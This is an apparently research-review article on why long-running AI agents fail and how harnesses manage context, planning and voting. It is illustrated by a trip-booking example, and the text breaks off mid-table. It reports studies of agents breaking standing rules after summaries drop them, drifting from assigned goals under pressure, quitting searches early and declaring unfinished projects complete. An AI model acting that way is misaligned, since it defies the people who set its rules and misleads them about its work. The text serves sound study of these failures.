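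A more direct test on agents gave a less worrying result. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) inserted part of an earlier run into an agent's history before it began a new attempt at a scientific task. In tasks with a well-defined procedure, such as building a model to predict a property from data, material from failed runs had little effect on success, though they mention some harm from failed runs elsewhere. A failed run also contains real tool results, which may help an agent enough to offset the mistakes. The running-sum histories contained no such useful information, so their effect may not carry over to agents at full strength.

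Mistakes can also survive outside the prompt, in the files an agent leaves behind. In *ChainSWE* (2026), Pakhomov and Nijkamp had coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers reset the code to a correct version each time, but only 36.5% when they had to build on the code left by earlier repairs. Clearing the agent's history would not remove those errors, because they are in the code itself.

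## How agents lose instructions and goals, and how context is managed

An agent that has made no mistakes so far can still go wrong if an instruction never reaches the model, or reaches it and has no effect. In the Lisbon trip, the agent could lose the rule about refundable fares in three ways before it books the first flight at step 6:

- The harness may cut the rule from the prompt. If it keeps only the latest few turns to save space, the manager's request has gone by step 6, and the model sees flight listings with no rule about them.
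- The rule may still be in the prompt but have no effect. The request is at the top, forty flight listings follow it, and the model books the cheapest seats anyway.
- A summary may omit or change the rule. After step 5, the harness might replace the history with "Lisbon trip for four, out 13 May, back 14 May; next, book the outbound flight". This is accurate but leaves out refunds. A summary that turned the rule into a "preference" for refundable fares would be nearly as bad, because a preference can give way to a low price.

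All three failures end in the same nonrefundable booking, so an engineer needs the exact prompt from step 6 to tell them apart. HORIZON classified the first two as memory limitation and forgetting, but had no category for a bad summary.

### Text the model reads but does not use

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) made the second kind of loss well known by showing that models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long input. *General Decision Models* (2026) found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model with a restricted set of possible outputs. On inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, all three were least accurate when the sentence they needed was near the middle.

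Accuracy also tends to fall as the input grows, an effect researchers have called context rot since 2025. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models with 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of documents, and all 26 did worse with more text. Most also invented answers more often when asked about things the documents never mentioned. GLM 4.5 Air's rate rose from 3.4% to 12.4%.

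How much a long context reduces accuracy depends on the task. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) added irrelevant text to two sets of questions. Accuracy dropped much further on HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, than on SQuAD, which requires finding only one. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), leading models such as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did well on several basic tasks with 128,000 tokens, but their scores collapsed as the tasks got harder. Finding one fact in a huge document is therefore a poor test for an agent, which usually has to combine several pieces of information, such as a date, a list of people and a rule.

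Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, asked whether length itself does the damage. A model divides its attention among the tokens in its prompt. If the evidence it needs has a score of *s*\* and every other token *j* has a score of *s<sub>j</sub>*, the evidence receives the share

*a*\* = *e*<sup>*s*\*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*s*\*</sup> + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *e*<sup>*s<sub>j</sub>*</sup>)

Suppose the evidence adds 100 to the softmax denominator and each of 1,000 irrelevant tokens adds 0.01. The evidence then gets 100/110 of the attention, or 91%. One more irrelevant token that adds 100 would cut that share to 100/210, or 48%.

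Liu hid sentences such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in longer texts and asked small open models for the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time when the surrounding text was neutral, even at 32,000 tokens. Its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the neutral text was replaced with similar sentences, some of which gave the river a different code.

Much of that drop was unavoidable. Nothing marked the right code, and at 32,000 tokens the prompt contained about 50 rival codes, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed at 97% or above in prompts of up to 2,048 tokens when the similar sentences never contradicted the evidence.

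An earlier experiment by Du and colleagues (2025) had suggested that length alone is harmful. They hid the added text from the model's attention but kept the distance it created, and accuracy still fell. In Liu's task, hiding 32,000 tokens this way lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving the same text visible didn't lower it at all, so the artificial gap may itself cause the drop. Length can still do harm, though. About 4,000 tokens of blank space lowered the same model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 59.1% to 36.0%.

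If Liu's findings carry over to larger models, forty flight listings alone wouldn't make the Lisbon agent overlook the refund rule, but an email from the finance department asking for the lowest fares might.

### Agents that give up early

In real runs, the prompt also fills with the agent's own failed attempts. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on difficult searches. As the prompt grew, the agents more often gave up or gave a wrong answer that they admitted was uncertain, long before the context window was full. Qwen3.5 ended 53.4% of its BrowseComp runs this way, although it averaged only 22 tool calls per run and had a 256,000-token window.

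Hard questions can cause both long searches and failures, so the long record may not be the cause of the failures. But agents also gave up on questions that they answered correctly in most of their other attempts. Among runs of similar length, agents generally gave up more often in those with more fruitless steps. Telling the agents to keep searching hardly helped, reducing the rate of giving up from 58.2% to 57.8% with GLM-4.7.

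These agents still had the question in their context, so they hadn't lost the instruction. A record full of failures seems to make an agent more likely to quit, much as self-conditioning makes it more likely to make new mistakes.

### When a summary drops a rule

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the third kind of loss. Each test session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by routine work and then a request that would break the rule. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, attempted nine such tasks three times each.

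No model broke a rule with the full history in the prompt, but after compaction, models broke rules in 30% of runs. The rate was 47% when models never received a rule, so compaction removed almost two thirds of the rules' effect. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

Chen then tested whether the summary caused the violations. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it read an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when it read a summary that lacked the rule, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. In another test, where models acted on summaries written by other models, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 53% of runs after reading a summary by DeepSeek, compared with 7% after reading its own. Its good record came from writing better summaries rather than from being a more careful agent.

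Compaction increased violations most for rules that only make sense within one organisation. Violations of these rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for rules against actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. The fare rule is in the first group because buying a nonrefundable ticket is normally fine.

Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. With a limit of 300 words, the summaries kept the rule 88% of the time, and agents broke it in 7% of runs. With a limit of 15 words, the summaries kept the rule only 23% of the time, and agents broke it in 28% of runs. A long task may also need several compactions, and each one can drop the rule. Over four rounds of compaction, the violation rate rose from 0% to 78%.

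Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, copies the rule to a protected place and puts it back in the prompt word for word after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero, and agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. Putting the rule in the system message, which many harnesses do not compact, worked equally well.

The harness can only pin a rule that it can recognise and quote, so it will miss unstated expectations, such as colleagues travelling on the same flight. A pinned rule can also become outdated. If the manager later allows cheaper fares, the harness has to replace the old text, or the agent will read two conflicting instructions.

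### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. The agent's actions begin to serve a different goal, even if it could still state the original one. This differs from forgetting, in which the agent lacks or overlooks a piece of information.

Suppose the refund rule stays in the Lisbon agent's prompt, but colleagues keep sending emails about the travel budget. The agent first accepts a booking with a small cancellation fee, then one with a partial refund, and finally a cheap nonrefundable one. It could still quote the rule, but it now books to save money. If it had just overlooked the rule once, it would have made one bad booking without this gradual change.

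Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four models from 2024 as portfolio managers at a fictional investment firm. The agent had to either maximise profit or minimise carbon emissions, and the two goals required buying different stocks. Over 30 simulated quarters, news reports and emails from stakeholders pushed it towards the other goal without telling it to switch.

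The researchers measured *φ*, the share of the available money that the agent invested in stocks that suited its goal, and compared runs with and without pressure:

drift = *φ*<sub>without</sub> − *φ*<sub>with</sub>

An agent that invested 80% in suitable stocks without pressure and 60% with it would score 0.2. A negative result counts as zero.

Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions. Drift fell sharply when the instructions described the goal as the agent's "one and only goal". So some of the original drift may have been a reasonable interpretation of a loose instruction, since a real fund manager would take investors' complaints seriously.

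In a second test, the agent had to pursue profit first and return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. In 240 runs, some with a first phase of more than 90,000 tokens, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought. Across the models, agents drifted more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones.

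Arike and colleagues tested whether distance from the instructions caused the drift by replacing the first phase with one repeated token, keeping the length the same. Drift was much lower in almost every case. They concluded that agents drift mostly because they copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, which would make drift related to self-conditioning.

The direct test of that idea gave weaker evidence. The researchers replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, and drift scores rose as the nonsense accumulated, but most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant. An agent that copies nonsense also stops trading properly, which isn't the same as pursuing the wrong goal.

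### Do newer models drift?

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with seven newer model versions from 2025, and GPT-4o mini for comparison. Under pressure alone, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters, while GPT-4o mini still drifted. The instructions were even more explicit than in the original study, so the improvement may not be due entirely to better models.

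The newer models did worse when they took over a run where GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

After a 32-quarter detour, even GPT-5-mini did not recover reliably. Most models put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones.

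This kind of drift depends on the setting. When the agent had to order a queue of emergency patients instead of trading stocks, most of the models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The pressure test used only one drifting GPT-4o mini run for the takeover, so the results do not show how often a current agent would inherit drift from another agent.

### Ways to manage the context

The remedies differ in what the model continues to read and in who makes that choice.

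| Method | What stays in the prompt | What leaves the prompt | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | A summary, sometimes with recent material | Most of the detailed history | The harness usually sets the trigger, and a model writes the summary |
| Trimming | The latest tool results | Older tool results | The harness, by a fixed rule |
| Notes in files | Notes the agent has reread | Anything the harness removes, whether or not the agent noted it | The agent chooses what to write and reread |
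| Retrieval | The parts of the record the agent asks for | The rest, which remains in storage | The agent |
| Subgoal memory | Every step of the current subgoal and a summary of each finished one | The steps of finished subgoals, which remain in storage | The agent decides when a subgoal is finished |
| Folding | The result of each finished subtask | The steps taken to reach it | The main agent delegates, and the subagent writes the result |

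Models can also learn during training to use these methods, which moves more of the decisions from the harness to the model.

### Compaction, trimming and fresh starts

Xia and colleagues compared seven ways to manage context in search agents. When Qwen3.5 summarised its history at 32,000 tokens, its accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 35.0% to 46.6%. The share of runs in which it gave up or offered an uncertain wrong answer fell by 51 percentage points, but the share that ended without any answer, because they reached the 100-turn limit or ran out of context, rose by 38 points.

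Trimming old tool results can also improve accuracy. GLM-4.7's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents, rose from 65.6% to 80.2% when the harness removed all tool results except those from the last three turns but kept the agent's reasoning. In the Lisbon trip, the same method would remove the client's invitation before the agent booked a flight. If the agent had noted the wrong date, the correct one would no longer be in the prompt to check against.

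Both methods are in everyday use. Daniel Vaughan's *Scroll* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex summarises the history once it reaches a set number of tokens. Anthropic advises starting with a summary that captures everything relevant, then cutting what is unnecessary, according to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a digest of one of the company's posts.

An Anthropic engineering post on building apps with long-running agents distinguishes compaction from a context reset, in which the harness clears the whole context window and starts a fresh agent with a file describing the current state and next steps. Anthropic introduced resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, and compaction alone did not stop this. The fresh agent doesn't carry a long history, but it depends entirely on the file for information about the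 earlier work.

With Claude Opus 4.5, the early finishes largely disappeared, so Anthropic removed the resets and relied on automatic compaction.

### Notes and retrieval

An agent can protect important facts by writing them to a file. A talk at the AI Engineer (2026) conference describes the files that Anthropic's coding agents create when they start a large project. These include a progress report, a full history of code changes, and a list of features that shows whether each one passes its tests. An agent in a later session reads these files to find out where to resume.

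There is little evidence that notes alone help agents. In one Anthropic comparison, a single agent built a game-making app whose games did not work, while three agents that communicated through files produced a playable game at over 20 times the cost. But the three-agent system also had a planner and a separate tester, so the comparison does not show how much the notes helped. The clearest evidence comes from Serval's ledger, where constant reminders prevented counting errors, but the experimenter ensured that every reminder was correct.

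A false or incomplete note can be worse than no note. The wrong date in the Lisbon trip was recorded in a note. ericfode's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of an Anthropic post, reports that agents have found some work already done in a project and declared the whole project finished. *COMPASS* uses a separate component, the Context Manager, to prepare notes.

Retrieval lets an agent look up earlier events when it needs them, so nobody has to guess in advance what will matter. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the harness writes every event to a permanent log outside the context window. The agent can then request a particular stretch of the log, such as the events just before an action. Anthropic chose this design because compaction and trimming irreversibly discard tokens that later steps may need.

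Lin and colleagues (2026) built a similar system that lets the agent search its past context with a program. Daniel Vaughan reports that it improved results by 37.4 percentage points on the hardest long-horizon benchmarks.

Retrieval still requires the agent to realise that something is missing. An agent whose summary omits the refund rule has no obvious reason to look for one. It may also retrieve a date or price that has since changed, and the model might then use that instead of the current one.

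### Subgoals and folded subtasks

*HiAgent* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses subgoals to decide when to summarise. The model names a subgoal, then takes steps towards it. When the model judges the subgoal complete, a summary of the result replaces those steps in the prompt. If the model later needs the details, it can retrieve the original record of any subgoal.

In the Lisbon trip, "find out who can travel and when" could cover steps 2 to 4. The agent would then keep one line of names and dates in its context instead of the staff directory, the invitation and four calendars.

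Hu and colleagues tested HiAgent with GPT-4 Turbo on five kinds of simulated task, such as stacking blocks and changing a tyre. On average, HiAgent raised the success rate from 21% to 42% and shortened the context by 35%. It helped most with changing the tyre, where success rose from 10% to 60%, and did not help with moving objects between rooms. Runs could last at most 30 steps, and the ordinary agent averaged 26, so some of the gain may have come from finishing before the limit.

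Naming subgoals without hiding the old steps also helped, but success was 20 percentage points lower than with the full method. Removing the summaries lowered success by 30 points, and removing retrieval lowered it by 10. These tests evidently used only some of the tasks. Hu and colleagues report a 30-point gain from subgoals alone, and adding that to the overall 21% would give a success rate above HiAgent's average.

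The method introduces a new risk because the model decides when a subgoal is complete. If it wrongly concludes that everyone is free, a one-line summary stating this as fact replaces the calendars in its context.

In folding, an agent gives each subtask to a subagent so that only the result returns to the main prompt. Xia and colleagues tested one version, FoldAgent. It was the best of the seven methods with Qwen3.5, raising average accuracy over three benchmarks from 54.4% to 64.9%. With GLM-4.7, it was the weakest of the seven at 57.5%, but still more accurate than an agent with no context management, which scored 51.8%.

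Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen3.5's greater skill as an agent, but they compared few models. A main agent has to choose sensible subtasks, pass on the relevant rules and notice when a result is inadequate.

### Models that manage their own context

OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction. OpenAI reported that the model could work coherently over millions of tokens in a single task. Measuring how much the training contributed would require a comparison with the same model given ordinary summaries.

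Such a model can learn which details tend to matter later, instead of using one fixed method for every task. But if training rewards finishing the work and rarely rewards obeying a standing rule, it does little to teach the model to keep such rules in its summaries. Chen's experiment found the same weakness in ordinary summaries designed to help work continue, though it did not test models trained this way.

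### Would a larger context window be enough?

The strongest case for larger windows is that the harness doesn't have to cut or summarise a record that fits in full. Chen's agents never broke a rule while the full history was visible, so a window large enough to avoid compaction would have prevented the violations. Neutral text did little harm in most of Liu's tests, and newer Claude models have needed fewer special measures to stay on track. A much larger window could therefore help with many tasks.

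It would not stop a model from overlooking text it can already read. The 26 models in the document test lost accuracy at 128,000 tokens, and Xia and colleagues' agents gave up with most of their context window unused. In Vending-Bench, too, breakdowns did not coincide with a full window.

Xia and colleagues came close to a direct test by changing how much history Qwen3.5 could accumulate before it wrote a summary.

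| When the agent summarised | Accuracy | Gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer | Ended without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% |
| At 48,000 tokens | 45.2% | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| At 64,000 tokens | 45.0% | 20.2% | 16.0% |
| Never | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0.0% |

The differences in accuracy among the first three rows are within the noise, but the agent that could fill its whole window did clearly worse. More room didn't help this model because much of the extra space went to failed searches. A task that depends on exact details from many earlier steps might give the opposite result.

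Some work will also produce more text than any fixed context window can hold. A million-token window can hold a long coding session, but not a project that generates several million tokens. A larger window doesn't carry information into the next session either.

A larger context window also does not remove outdated text. If the Lisbon agent notes 15 May and later corrects it to 14 May, the full record still contains both dates, along with every flight and hotel it considered for the wrong day.

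## Planning, supervising and dividing long tasks

An agent can have every fact it needs in its prompt and carry out each step correctly, yet still fail because it sticks to a plan that no longer works. Suppose the Lisbon agent looks for a flight leaving the evening before the workshop and finds none. It may only need to try a second airport. But if no airline flies that evening, the team has to leave in the morning, and the later bookings have to change too. The agent has to work out which problem it has before deciding what to do next.

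Wan and colleagues call these two kinds of work tactical and strategic reasoning. Tactical reasoning means deciding how to carry out the current step of the plan, assuming the plan is still valid. Strategic reasoning means reviewing the steps so far and deciding whether to keep the plan, revise it or finish. Their system, COMPASS, assigns the two jobs to separate agents. MAKER, which has nearly the opposite design, fixes the strategy in advance and gives every step to a fresh worker.

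### Persist or change course, stop or continue

Strategic reasoning involves two recurring decisions, and an agent can get each one wrong in two ways. The examples in the table come from Wan and colleagues.

| Situation | Right decision | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A local problem, such as search terms that are too narrow | Persist and refine the terms | Abandon the whole approach |
| A dead end, such as a data service that has stopped working for good | Change course and use another source | Keep retrying the service |
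| A correct answer that the agent has verified | Stop and return it | Keep exploring |
| A wrong answer, such as one with a sign error | Continue and recheck the calculation | Submit it |

An agent that never changes course will never abandon a good plan, but it will also never leave a dead end. A useful supervisor therefore has to reduce one error, abandoning good plans or persisting with bad ones, by more than it increases the other.

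Partway through a run, it can be hard for an agent to tell whether to persist or change course. One BrowseComp question asks for a football match from 1990 to 1994 with a Brazilian referee, four yellow cards and an early substitution for an injury. In an example from Wan and colleagues, the agent's second search turned up the correct match, Ireland against Romania, but with the referee, Wright, described as not Brazilian. The agent kept looking at World Cup matches, and in its third search it found that the referee was José Roberto Wright, a Brazilian. Persisting was correct, but the evidence after the second search would have looked much the same if persisting had been a mistake.

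### How far ahead to plan

An agent can write a full plan before it starts, or plan one step at a time, using each result to plan the next. A full plan takes less computation and makes it easier to keep the steps consistent with one another, but an unexpected result can invalidate the rest of it. Planning at every step adapts better to such results, but the agent may lose track of the overall task.

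Chen and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Otani and colleagues of agents that use tools to work with data. Agents that wrote a full plan and revised it only when necessary were as accurate as agents that planned every step, and used a third to half as many tokens. Replanning after every action is therefore wasteful for at least some well-defined tasks. Chen and colleagues expect frequent replanning to be more useful in less predictable environments, but say this still lacks a clean test.

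An agent that revises its plan only when necessary must also notice when the plan has failed. COMPASS gives that job to a second agent.

### COMPASS: a supervisor and a fresh brief

COMPASS has three main components, each a language model with its own prompt. They work in a loop:

1. The Meta-Thinker reads the question and drafts a rough plan.
2. The Main Agent works from a short brief, making one tool call at a time in an ordinary ReAct loop. Its prompt tells it not to evaluate overall progress.
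3. The Meta-Thinker follows the Main Agent's record in parallel. If it notices repeated failures, contradictions, misuse of a tool or signs that the task is complete, it can interrupt and call for a change of course, a check or an end to the run.
4. After an interruption, the Context Manager writes a new brief, typically of no more than 200 to 300 tokens. It restates the task and lists the verified facts, the constraints and corrections, the open questions and the next two to four actions.
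5. The Main Agent continues from the new brief. When the Meta-Thinker decides to stop, another prompt produces the final answer.

For the Lisbon trip, every brief would include the rule about refundable fares among its constraints. But the Meta-Thinker reads only the current round and its brief, so it could easily miss a wrong date recorded as a verified fact in an earlier round.

Wan and colleagues compared COMPASS with simpler designs, running them all on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scores are from 2025, so the differences between the designs are more informative than the scores themselves.

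| Design | BrowseComp | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with search and browsing | 16.8% | 58.6% | 14.8% |
| The same agent with a tool for reviewing its reasoning | 26.4% | 61.6% | 20.6% |
| The same agent with a further tool for selecting context | 29.8% | 63.1% | 28.4% |
| A manager that calls other agents as tools | 31.8% | 65.5% | 28.6% |
| COMPASS | 35.4% | 67.8% | 31.7% |

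### How much comes from separating the roles?

COMPASS scored 18.6 points higher on BrowseComp than the agent with only search and browsing. A single agent given the same functions as tools gained 13 of those points, so separating the roles accounts for at most 5.6. COMPASS scored only 3.6 points higher than the manager design, which also divides the work among agents.

Without the Context Manager, COMPASS scored 26.4%, the same as the single agent with a reviewing tool. So a separate supervisor was no better than a tool unless it was combined with fresh briefs. Without the Meta-Thinker, the score fell to 15.2%, slightly below the agent with only search and browsing. The Context Manager refreshes the brief after the Meta-Thinker interrupts, so it probably did little in this test, and the low score doesn't show that fresh briefs are useless on their own.

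The Meta-Thinker improved the decision to persist or change course. A language model judged that the system responded correctly to 12% of dead ends without the Meta-Thinker and 48% with it. The rate of correctly persisting fell only from 92% to 85%.

Changing plans more often did not always help. When the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the briefs, the system handled slightly more dead ends correctly (52%), but it correctly persisted only 74% of the time. It used more tokens than the full system and scored 31.8%.

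Supervision also requires more computation. The full system used 185,000 tokens, compared with 85,000 without the Meta-Thinker. A single agent could use the extra tokens for more searches or a second attempt, so a fair test of separate roles would give it the same budget. Wan and colleagues found that running several attempts in parallel and combining the results raised COMPASS's BrowseComp score to 43.7%, a larger gain than the one from separating the roles.

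All three benchmarks consist of questions with short answers. The Main Agent can usually abandon a line of research without undoing anything, whereas the Lisbon agent may already have bought the flights when the supervisor interrupts.

### MAKER: a fresh worker for every step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes MAKER, which Meyerson and colleagues built to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The disks start in a stack on one of three pegs, and the player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

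MAKER uses a separate model call, or worker, for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a complete strategy. Under this strategy, the worker moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it. Otherwise, the worker makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The worker returns its move and the new position, which the program passes to the next worker.

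No worker reads the full history of moves, so the prompt stays short and old mistakes can't make new ones more likely through self-conditioning. The three lists of disks and the previous move contain everything that matters for the next decision, so nothing needed is lost when one worker takes over from another.

Most tasks are harder to hand over, because someone has to know in advance what each worker will need, such as the refund rule for the Lisbon flights.

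The strategy also removes the need for the decisions that COMPASS's supervisor has to make, because the plan never needs to change and the task ends when the disks reach the other peg. MAKER therefore shows that a system can carry out a very long plan reliably, but it doesn't test whether a system can create or revise one.

### Why voting works

A fresh worker still makes mistakes. GPT-4.1 mini, the model Meyerson and colleagues chose, made roughly one error per 1,000 moves, so it would almost certainly fail well before the millionth move. MAKER therefore samples answers for each move until one has *k* more votes than any other.

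Suppose the calls are independent, and each gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. A shared wrong answer is the hardest case, because different wrong answers would split their votes.

Consider any series of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by *k*. If it contains *j* wrong votes, it contains *j* + *k* right ones, and its probability is *p*<sup>*j*+*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*j*</sup>. Reversing every vote gives a series in which the wrong answer wins, with probability *p*<sup>*j*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*j*+*k*</sup>. The first series is (*p* / (1 − *p*))<sup>*k*</sup> times as likely as the second, whatever the value of *j*. The same ratio therefore applies to the two outcomes overall, which gives

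chance that the right answer wins = *p*<sup>*k*</sup> / (*p*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

| Accuracy of one call | Accuracy with a lead of 3 | Accuracy with a lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 23% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 90% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

Voting amplifies whichever answer is more likely, so in this case it helps only if *p* is above 50%.

At 99.9% accuracy per call, a lead of two reduces the error rate to about one in a million, which gives only a 35% chance of a perfect run over 1,048,575 moves. A lead of three reduces the error rate to about one in a billion and raises that chance to 99.9%. MAKER used a lead of three and completed every move correctly.

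With this accuracy, each extra vote of lead cuts the error rate by a factor of 999, so a lead of four would be enough for a task about a thousand times longer. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*, so the total number of calls grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*, only slightly faster than the length of the task. With a lead of three, the full puzzle took more than three million calls.

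Giving each worker a longer stretch would cost much more under this voting rule, because whole sequences of moves would have to match. In Meyerson and colleagues' formula, giving each worker *m* moves multiplies the cost by about 1 / *p*<sup>*m*−1</sup>, where *p* is the accuracy per move. At 99% accuracy, that factor is 2.7 for stretches of 100 moves and about 23,000 for stretches of 1,000.

### When copies make the same mistake

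The formula works only if the right answer is the more likely one at every step, and a high average accuracy doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a worker is always right on 999 steps of a task and right 40% of the time on the remaining one. With a lead of three, its chance of success is 23%, though success would be almost certain if every step had the worker's average accuracy of 99.94%. A lead of ten would lower the chance to 2%, and without voting it would be 40%.

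In this example, the same step is hard for every copy. Their answers to that step are still independent samples, but most are wrong.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, give a simple model of the resulting limit. If each copy fails with probability *ε* and a share *ρ* of the failures affects all copies at once, voting can't reduce the error rate below *ρε*. If *ε* is 10% and *ρ* is 20%, at least 2% of answers will be wrong, however many copies vote.

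Meyerson and colleagues checked for shared mistakes by running GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 random moves, and it got no move wrong both times. This rules out the worst case, in which the same ten or so moves would have gone wrong in both runs, but a sample of that size could still miss a few difficult moves among a million.

One move in the full run, the 10,241st, took 18 votes. The list of disks on one peg ended with the smallest, which was the top disk, but some answers had the first disk listed as the top one. They then made an illegal move, placing disk 13 on top of disk 2. These answers expressed the resulting position in two different ways, which split their votes between two candidates. The correct move eventually won.

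MAKER reduces such problems by discarding suspect answers before the vote, meaning those longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. The error rate rose to about 10% once answers passed roughly 700 tokens, often because the model was confused and going in circles. Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much. But discarding them and the badly formatted ones reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which matters more for voting than the average error rate does.

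### When right answers don't match

MAKER can count votes because each Towers of Hanoi move has one right answer and a program can check whether two answers are identical. A programming task can have many correct solutions, which can split the vote. Suppose 60% of answers are correct but divided evenly among six programs, while 20% are the same incorrect program. The incorrect program wins because each correct one gets only 10% of the votes.

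*DIANOIA* (2026) found that voting among five samples added only 2.0 points on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and 0.5 points on a test of function calls. Its system instead chooses among programs by what happens when they run, so their text doesn't have to match. The Lisbon agent could use voting to choose a flight number, but it would need another way to compare five differently worded itineraries.

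Meyerson and colleagues took a first step beyond fixed plans in a preliminary experiment on multiplication. Agents proposed ways to divide each problem, and other agents voted on the proposals and the results. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Multiplication has exact answers and splits neatly into parts, so a task where people disagree about the right plan would be a harder test.

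### LEAD and the problem of hard steps

Pushkin and Abbé (2026) argue in *LEAD* that dividing a task into extremely small steps creates a "no-recovery bottleneck". If one worker returns a wrong position, the next worker accepts it as correct and has no history to check it against.

They tested this on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides on a row with one empty cell. The shortest solution has (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, so *n* = 13 takes only 195. As in MAKER, the prompt contained a complete strategy. The table gives success rates for o4-mini over 50 runs.

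| Method | *n* = 11 (143 moves) | *n* = 12 (168 moves) | *n* = 13 (195 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh worker for each move | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Fresh workers with voting, lead of 3 | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |

Errors in the Towers of Hanoi were rare at every step. In Checkers Jumping, most steps were almost always right, but once *n* reached 12, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few steps, and voting can't fix those errors.

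GPT-5.2's results make it even clearer that length wasn't the main problem. With voting, it succeeded in 20% of runs at *n* = 13, 100% at *n* = 14, none at *n* = 15 and 96% at *n* = 16. A puzzle with more moves can be easier if it avoids the positions where the model tends to go wrong. The hard steps also differed between models, so voting among different models might work better than voting among copies of one.

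LEAD gives workers some context back. It first samples several answers for the next move and accepts the move if all the answers match. If they differ, it generates sequences of eight moves, some starting from the current position and some from the one before. It then chooses the disputed move by a vote across these sequences.

Starting earlier can make a hard step easier. At *n* = 15, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started at that move, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. For o4-mini at *n* = 13, LEAD's success rate fell from 76% to 28% without lookahead, and to zero when LEAD didn't combine sequences from different starting positions.

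LEAD uses a lot of tokens for a short puzzle. At *n* = 13, it used about 7 million per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone.

LEAD doesn't undo mistakes either. It rejects any sequence that conflicts with a move it has already accepted, so once it accepts a wrong move, that move is permanent. It gets past the bottleneck by making such errors less likely.

The comparison is also an incomplete test of MAKER. On two of the hardest steps, o4-mini's main error was to leave one checker out of a long row, which made the board too short. MAKER's format check for the Towers of Hanoi rejects any position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. A similar check that counted the checkers would have removed these boards before the vote, but the voting method in the table had none. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that giving each checker its own label might also help, but leave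 this for later work.

### How finely to divide a task

A general argument against dividing work among agents is that a summary can't contain more information about the task than the history it came from, so replacing the history with a summary could only hurt a single agent that used its whole history perfectly. Anchan and Sen note that this argument depends on the agent staying accurate as its prompt grows, but real agents often become less accurate.

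They treat the choice as a trade-off. A fresh agent has a shorter prompt and makes fewer mistakes, but each handoff may lose something. In one example, an agent reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. A fresh agent fails about 1% of the time on its first transaction, a single agent fails 19% of the time by the hundredth, and each handoff carries a 2% risk. Under their assumptions, the chance of getting all 100 transactions right is as follows.

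| Transactions per agent | Handoffs | Chance that all 100 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.002% |
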